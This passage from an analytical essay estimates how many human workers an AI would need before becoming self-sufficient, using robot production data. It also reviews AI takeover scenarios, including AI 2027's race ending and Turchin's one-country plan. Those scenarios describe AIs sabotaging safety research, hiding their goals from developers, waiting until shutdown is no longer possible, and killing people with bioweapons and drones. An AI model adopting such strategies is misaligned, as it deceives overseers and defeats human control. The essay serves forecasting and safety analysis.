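- At one halving every six months, it takes 7.5 years.

Going from 1,000 people to one takes about ten more halvings, or 25 in all. If the halvings were evenly spaced and the number reached one at Lee's median of fifty years, it would halve every two years and fall to 1,000 after 30 years. On Cotra's ten-year forecast, it would fall to 1,000 after six years. In both cases an AI could get by with about 1,000 people long before it could do without people altogether, so Lee's forecast leaves less time to prepare than the fifty-year median suggests.

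The actual number of people AI needs probably won't fall steadily. It may rise at first, because AI companies are hiring builders and electricians for new data centres and power stations. Lee's argument about scattered sites implies that the fall would then slow down, because the remaining jobs would be the hardest to automate. But if Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, a single software improvement could eliminate many different jobs at once.

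### Robots in use in 2026

Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what to watch. Cotra said she would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of ordinary industrial robots in use rose by 9 per cent in 2025 and has more than doubled in seven years. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. If the number of people AI needs halved only as fast as this stock of robots doubles, 15 halvings would take about a century.

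These robots also work among many people. Even South Korea, which has the most robots for its workforce, has about eight manufacturing employees per robot, based on I-Connect007's figure of 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees. Asia as a whole had 131 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, or 76 employees per robot, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026).

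Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sold that year, partly because it left out consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites estimates for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

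This looks like the rise that Lee said would count against him, but most buyers don't seem to want the robots for ordinary work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that more than 60 per cent of the robots shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or collecting data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent. According to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), the firm that counted 19,100 robots found instead that over 70 per cent went to industrial and commercial uses. The two firms may use different categories, since a robot that a shop hires to dance at its opening could count as either entertainment or commerce.

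The robotics federation's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per plant. Humanoids often need a remote human operator, according to a federation press release reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). A remotely operated robot may move a job from the factory floor to an office rather than eliminate it.

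### Whether factories could make enough robots

If humanoids did become useful, factories could probably make enough of them for Cotra's forecast. Suppose manufacturers ship 54,000 in 2026, which they will if the fourth quarter matches the third. Suppose also that each robot replaces one person and never breaks. The table shows when the total would pass 30 million.

| Production doubles every | Robots made in 2030 | Total passes 30 million in |
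|---|---|---|
| Six months | 13.8 million | 2031 |
| Year | 864,000 | 2035 |
| Two years | 216,000 | 2041 |

Denain and Rivière looked at how fast factories could expand if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They thought 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million plausible. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world now makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Doubling every six months is therefore probably too fast, but doubling every year looks well within reach and would produce 30 million robots within Cotra's ten years.

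The factories themselves would need relatively few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's largest. About 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, not counting the workers who make the parts. In China, each plant might take six to nine months to build.

The calculation works only if the robots are good enough to replace people and people want to buy them. Those conditions are a better reason to doubt Cotra's forecast than the number of robots.

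### Four failures in every hundred

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable model for controlling robots. The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. DeepMind did not disclose how long the robots took or how many attempts they made, so the rate could mean one failure in 25 attempts or 40 in 1,000.

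Whether 96 per cent is good enough depends on who deals with the failures. If a robot handles 500 parts in an eight-hour shift and a person needs two minutes to fix each mistake, the robot's 20 mistakes take 40 minutes to fix, so one person can look after 12 robots. At 99.9 per cent, one person could look after 480. That improvement alone would cut the number of people needed by a factor of 40, or a little over five halvings. Lee's experience with Waymo is a reason to expect the improvement to be slow, unless the robots learn to correct their own mistakes.

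The model did less well on some household jobs, but it improved very quickly. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, compares it with an earlier model. The success rate rose from zero to 93 per cent for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging cup, and from zero to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. This is not the stagnation that would have made Cotra change her mind. But the model still fails at sweeping about half the time, so it is a long way from being able to replace a transformer.

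### Plants with few people

A few factories already run for long periods with almost nobody inside. The Japanese company FANUC has plants where robots build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. People still design the robots, make many of the parts and repair the machines, so these plants are closer to Lee's picture of automation than to adequacy.

Chip-making is also highly automated, yet it employs many people. Overhead vehicles carry wafers around TSMC's plants, but the company has more than 80,000 employees. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, has more than 40,000. Together they account for less than half a per cent of the 30 million people Cotra guesses AI needs. If her guess is about right, nearly all of those people work elsewhere, where automation is less profitable. This is a serious problem for her forecast, and the strong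 incentive to automate TSMC does little to solve it.

Mining companies have automated some of the most remote jobs. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia, and controllers monitor them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. It still employs thousands of people at the mines, many of whom maintain the equipment.

A nuclear power station usually employs several hundred people, while a large gas-fired one may need only a few dozen, and some hydroelectric dams run with nobody on site. The crews who repair power lines after a storm are much harder to replace, because every fault is in a different place. Even without better robots, though, an AI could need fewer people if it chose simpler equipment. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries needs no fuel deliveries and few line crews. Byrnes's example of a single chip powered by a rooftop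 solar panel is the extreme case.

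## AI 2027 and similar scenarios: people build the robots first

Several writers think that an AI would need robots before it could get rid of people, but that people would willingly build them. Companies would pay well for robots that could mine copper and mend power lines, and governments would want robots for their armies, so the AI might not have to replace human workers in secret. The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario has two endings, and its writers found the "race" ending more plausible.

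### The race ending

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. By September it is running 300,000 copies of a misaligned AI called Agent-4. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks the evidence to the press. With a Chinese company only two months behind, a committee of company managers and government officials votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

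In November Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and members of Congress. It might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gives good advice and trades favours instead. It has no hypnotic powers, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still work if it were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

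In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and a Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and nobody has to wait for permits. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity goes into building more factories. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

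In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race and replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1. They believe it will serve them both, but the two AIs have made a bargain, and Consensus-1 shares the AIs' goals. More zones open around the world. Most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

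### Why the AI waits

Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that the AI is in no hurry because it thinks people are very unlikely to take back control, and it wants to be extremely confident that it can survive alone. He puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, about a year before the robots arrive in large numbers. People still do nearly all the physical work at that point and could cut the power, but they don't because the officials who would have to give the order trust Agent-5.

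For similar reasons, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from OpenBrain. The leading companies own most of the chips, so a runaway copy would soon fall behind the AIs that stayed inside. An AI that stays can end up directing some of the most powerful people in the world, so it doesn't need a secret headquarters like the one in Karnofsky's plan.

A rough calculation suggests that the AI waits about long enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to support itself, and faster while it could trade with the human economy. Suppose robot production doubles once a year after reaching a million a month:

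- During 2029 the zones make about 17 million robots.
- In the first half of 2030 they make about 14 million more.
- The total is over 31 million, not counting those made in 2028.

The total of 31 million robots is close to 30 million, the earlier reading of Cotra's guess about how many people AI needs. If each robot replaced one person and kept working, the AI would become self-sufficient at about the time it attacks. The match is partly luck, since both numbers are guesses. But in the story, the robot economy fills "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030. 31 million robots would not fill that much space, so the scenario seems to need much faster growth than one doubling a year.

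Lifland is least sure of the part where the AI kills people. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, because an AI with so much industry could keep people alive with a very small share of its resources.

### How the forecast has changed

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to overtake people, but their median estimates were later. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland said Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work had moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's own median was about 2035, with superintelligence a year later.

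Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that AI had progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the scenario. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, 16 months later than OpenBrain achieves it in the scenario. If all later events were delayed by the same amount, the attack would come in late 2031.

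The group also admits that one of its predictions seems to have failed. In the scenario, the Chinese government begins merging the country's AI companies into a single project in mid-2026. The group's model now includes the time developers need to retrain an AI after each improvement, which makes the last steps to superintelligence somewhat slower.

Nobody can yet check the robot part of the forecast in the same way, because it begins only after superintelligence.

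### Car factories and bomber plants

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that robots and cars probably need similar parts and materials, so a rich company with a superintelligence would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. American car companies did something like this in the Second World War, when the country's aircraft production grew enormously. Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, and Kokotajlo guesses it made a few hundred a year when the war there began.

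He thinks superintelligent managers might convert an economy about five times as fast as people did in wartime. He argues that the best industrialists are much faster than very good ones. If Elon Musk can build things twice as fast as other leading industrialists, people are probably not near the limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

This is weak support for any particular number, because good management can't make physical processes such as the hardening of concrete go five times as fast. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and was making about one aircraft an hour in 1944. At five times the speed, those three years would become about seven months. Willow Run was also a new factory, not a converted one. Denain and Rivière expect the need for new factories to be the first constraint on robots too, and think output can't rise much above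 its present trend until those factories open. Across all types of robot, production now doubles about every three years on average.

Their most optimistic figure was 10 million humanoids a year, three years after robots became able to do most manual work. The zones are making 12 million robots a year within about one year of superintelligence. These include many kinds of robot, some presumably simpler than humanoids, but the expansion is still very fast.

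An appendix to *AI 2027* defends the yearly doubling by comparing the weight of a factory with the weight of what it makes:

- The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, Tesla's Shanghai factory would weigh about 590,000 tons.
- The factory makes 750,000 cars a year, weighing about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in all.
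- It therefore makes its own weight in cars in about five months.

But the calculation leaves out the steel mills, parts makers and mines that supply a car factory. If these weighed five times as much as the factory, the whole system would need more than two years to make its own weight.

Until there are enough robots, people have to build the factories. Kokotajlo imagines hiring millions of them, including many who know nothing about construction. The AI would watch through each worker's phone and tell them where every part goes.

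Cotra's workers with earpieces would keep an AI running, whereas these workers would build the robots that would replace them. Instructions would help less with jobs that take practice. An AI can tell a beginner which pipe to weld, but it can't give him a steady hand. The AI could partly avoid this problem by designing factories that people can bolt together from finished parts.

### Turchin's scenario: one country first

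Alexey Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (2023) describes a three-step takeover that needs neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology.

The AI begins by taking over one country through a human puppet, such as an elected leader or a dictator whom it secretly advises. Turchin thinks the people in charge of nuclear weapons are too cautious to give an AI control of them, but the AI would gain that control by taking over the country. It takes only one country at first because taking over different governments requires different methods, and taking several at once would be hard. The delay may give other AIs time to take over other countries.

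Next, the AI builds robots, including humanoids that can operate machines made for people. It is most exposed to foreign attack at this stage, so it hides the work at first, probably underground. It may also hack rival AIs abroad to slow them down. Turchin guesses this stage might take about a year and expects chip factories to be the hardest part.

Finally, the AI attacks the rest of the world. Drones spread many engineered diseases at once, nuclear missiles destroy bunkers and anything that could strike back, and swarms of drones hunt the survivors.

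Turchin says the robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so an AI that started there would need two doublings. A country with 1 per cent of world output would need nearly seven, and to finish in a year it would have to double its economy about every eight weeks. Turchin admits that such an economy could be difficult to hide. No country can make advanced chips by itself, so foreign governments that became suspicious could cut off the AI's supplies.

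### The industrial explosion

*The industrial explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about economic growth, not a takeover. It estimates how fast physical production could grow once AI had automated all mental work, and divides the growth into three stages.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | Ten times as much output within a few years |
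| Robot factories | Robots and other machines | One doubling about every year, using present physical technology |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopic machines | Possibly one doubling a week |

The weekly figure comes from Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, in which Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for such growth and the limits natural resources would set. Those limits would matter very soon, because one tonne of machines that doubled every week would outweigh all the world's buildings, roads and equipment, roughly a trillion tonnes, in 40 weeks.

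In these estimates, if human labour raised output tenfold in three years, output would double about every eleven months, slightly faster than the robot factories would. But people could make this gain only once because the number of workers is limited, whereas robots could build more robots. An AI in charge of a willing workforce might therefore become rich and well armed before it had many robots.

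David Manheim, a reader of *The industrial explosion*, thought its estimate for human labour might be much too low, because the best workers may be many times better than the average. That difference would help only if an AI could coach ordinary workers to roughly the level of the best.

### What people would see

| | *AI 2027* | Turchin's scenario | *The industrial explosion* |
|---|---|---|---|
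| What people can see | Factories, robots and weapons, built openly | An apparently normal government, and few robots until late | Very fast growth |
| When the AI becomes hard to stop | End of 2027, before most of the robots exist | When its robots and hidden data centres could survive an attack | Probably when factories no longer need people |
| Whom it must deceive | Its developers and political leaders, about its goals | Its own country and foreign governments, about who rules and what they are building | Nobody, since an AI that people controlled could cause the same growth |

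The workers in *AI 2027* know that they are building robots for an AI, and their work is legal. The AI hides only its goals, which no human helper needs to know, so it avoids the main weakness of Karnofsky's plan, which depends on many accomplices keeping quiet. Turchin's AI has a harder task, because soldiers, engineers and foreign spies might notice an underground industry.

Deceiving developers is difficult too, since they can test the AI whenever they like. In AI 2027, researchers at OpenBrain find evidence against Agent-4, and the company would have stopped using it if two committee members had voted differently. The takeover then succeeds because so many people want what the AI offers, including governments that want weapons and investors that want profits, so nobody treats the robot factories as an alarm. On Lifland's account, anyone who waited for millions of robots before worrying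 would be about a year too late.

### What could slow the factories down

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, doubted that companies would convert every car factory just because they could, since lobbying, regulation and slow adoption of new technology usually delay even profitable inventions. Kokotajlo agreed that these would slow the conversion "enormously" and said this was why it took a whole year in the scenario. He argued that wartime governments had faced the same obstacles, so a forecast based on wartime experience already includes them.

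That is true only if governments feel as threatened as they did in World War II. Kokotajlo expects rivalry between the United States and China to make them feel that way. He also expects profit to help, because investors who made money on a $100 billion project would be keen to fund a trillion-dollar one. But Americans accepted rationing after Japan attacked their country, and they might be less patient with an arms race that an AI recommended.

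Critics have also suggested that the world might run out of some essential mineral. Kokotajlo looked into several and found none scarce enough to change the scenario, though he gave no figures. He is probably right for the first few years. If a robot weighs 70 kilograms, 12 million of them weigh 840,000 tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the weight of the cars made each year. The new factories would need far more material than the robots, and precision gears would run short long before steel did. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superintelligences to have opened new mines, some on the seabed, by the time the robot economy outgrows the existing ones.

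Rodriguez also asked whether robots could learn physical work so quickly. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligence would, by definition, need no more practice than a person.

His reply deals with how robots would learn, but not with how long they would last. Running a joint for 10,000 hours takes about 14 months, however intelligent its designer is. Engineers can speed up the test with heavier loads, but they may miss faults that appear only in ordinary use. If every robot had a joint that failed after a year, the zones would have made at least 12 million faulty robots before anyone found out. This is a good reason to think the scenario's robot boom would take longer than in the story, even if it took much less than the 10 to 20 years Lee expects.

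### Whether rivals would allow it

A government that sees a rival building a robot army has a reason to attack before the army is ready. Turchin's AI tries to avoid such an attack by hiding. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China both build robots, and each fears falling behind more than it fears its own AI. In November 2027, China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but American leaders refuse because they think they are winning.

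The AI Futures Project's own war games, in which people played governments, companies and AIs, give some reason to doubt that refusal to make a deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there was strong demand for a deal in probably most of these games. The main obstacle was that neither side could be sure the other wasn't cheating. Better ways to check what each country's AI chips were doing might therefore stop the race before the factories opened.

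Without a deal, other countries would have little time to respond. If a country with a tenth of world output doubled its economy every year while everyone else kept doubling theirs every twenty, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined after a little over three years. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth, in which case a country could take the lead in industry even if a rival built advanced AI first.

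*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's group gives something like this plan a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. The deal halts AI at about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, but countries still let the number of robots grow by up to one doubling a year. Large numbers of robots put up apartment buildings, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. If a superintelligence arrived in 2040, machines would already be doing most of the work, so people would need to have used the delay to learn how to build one they could trust.
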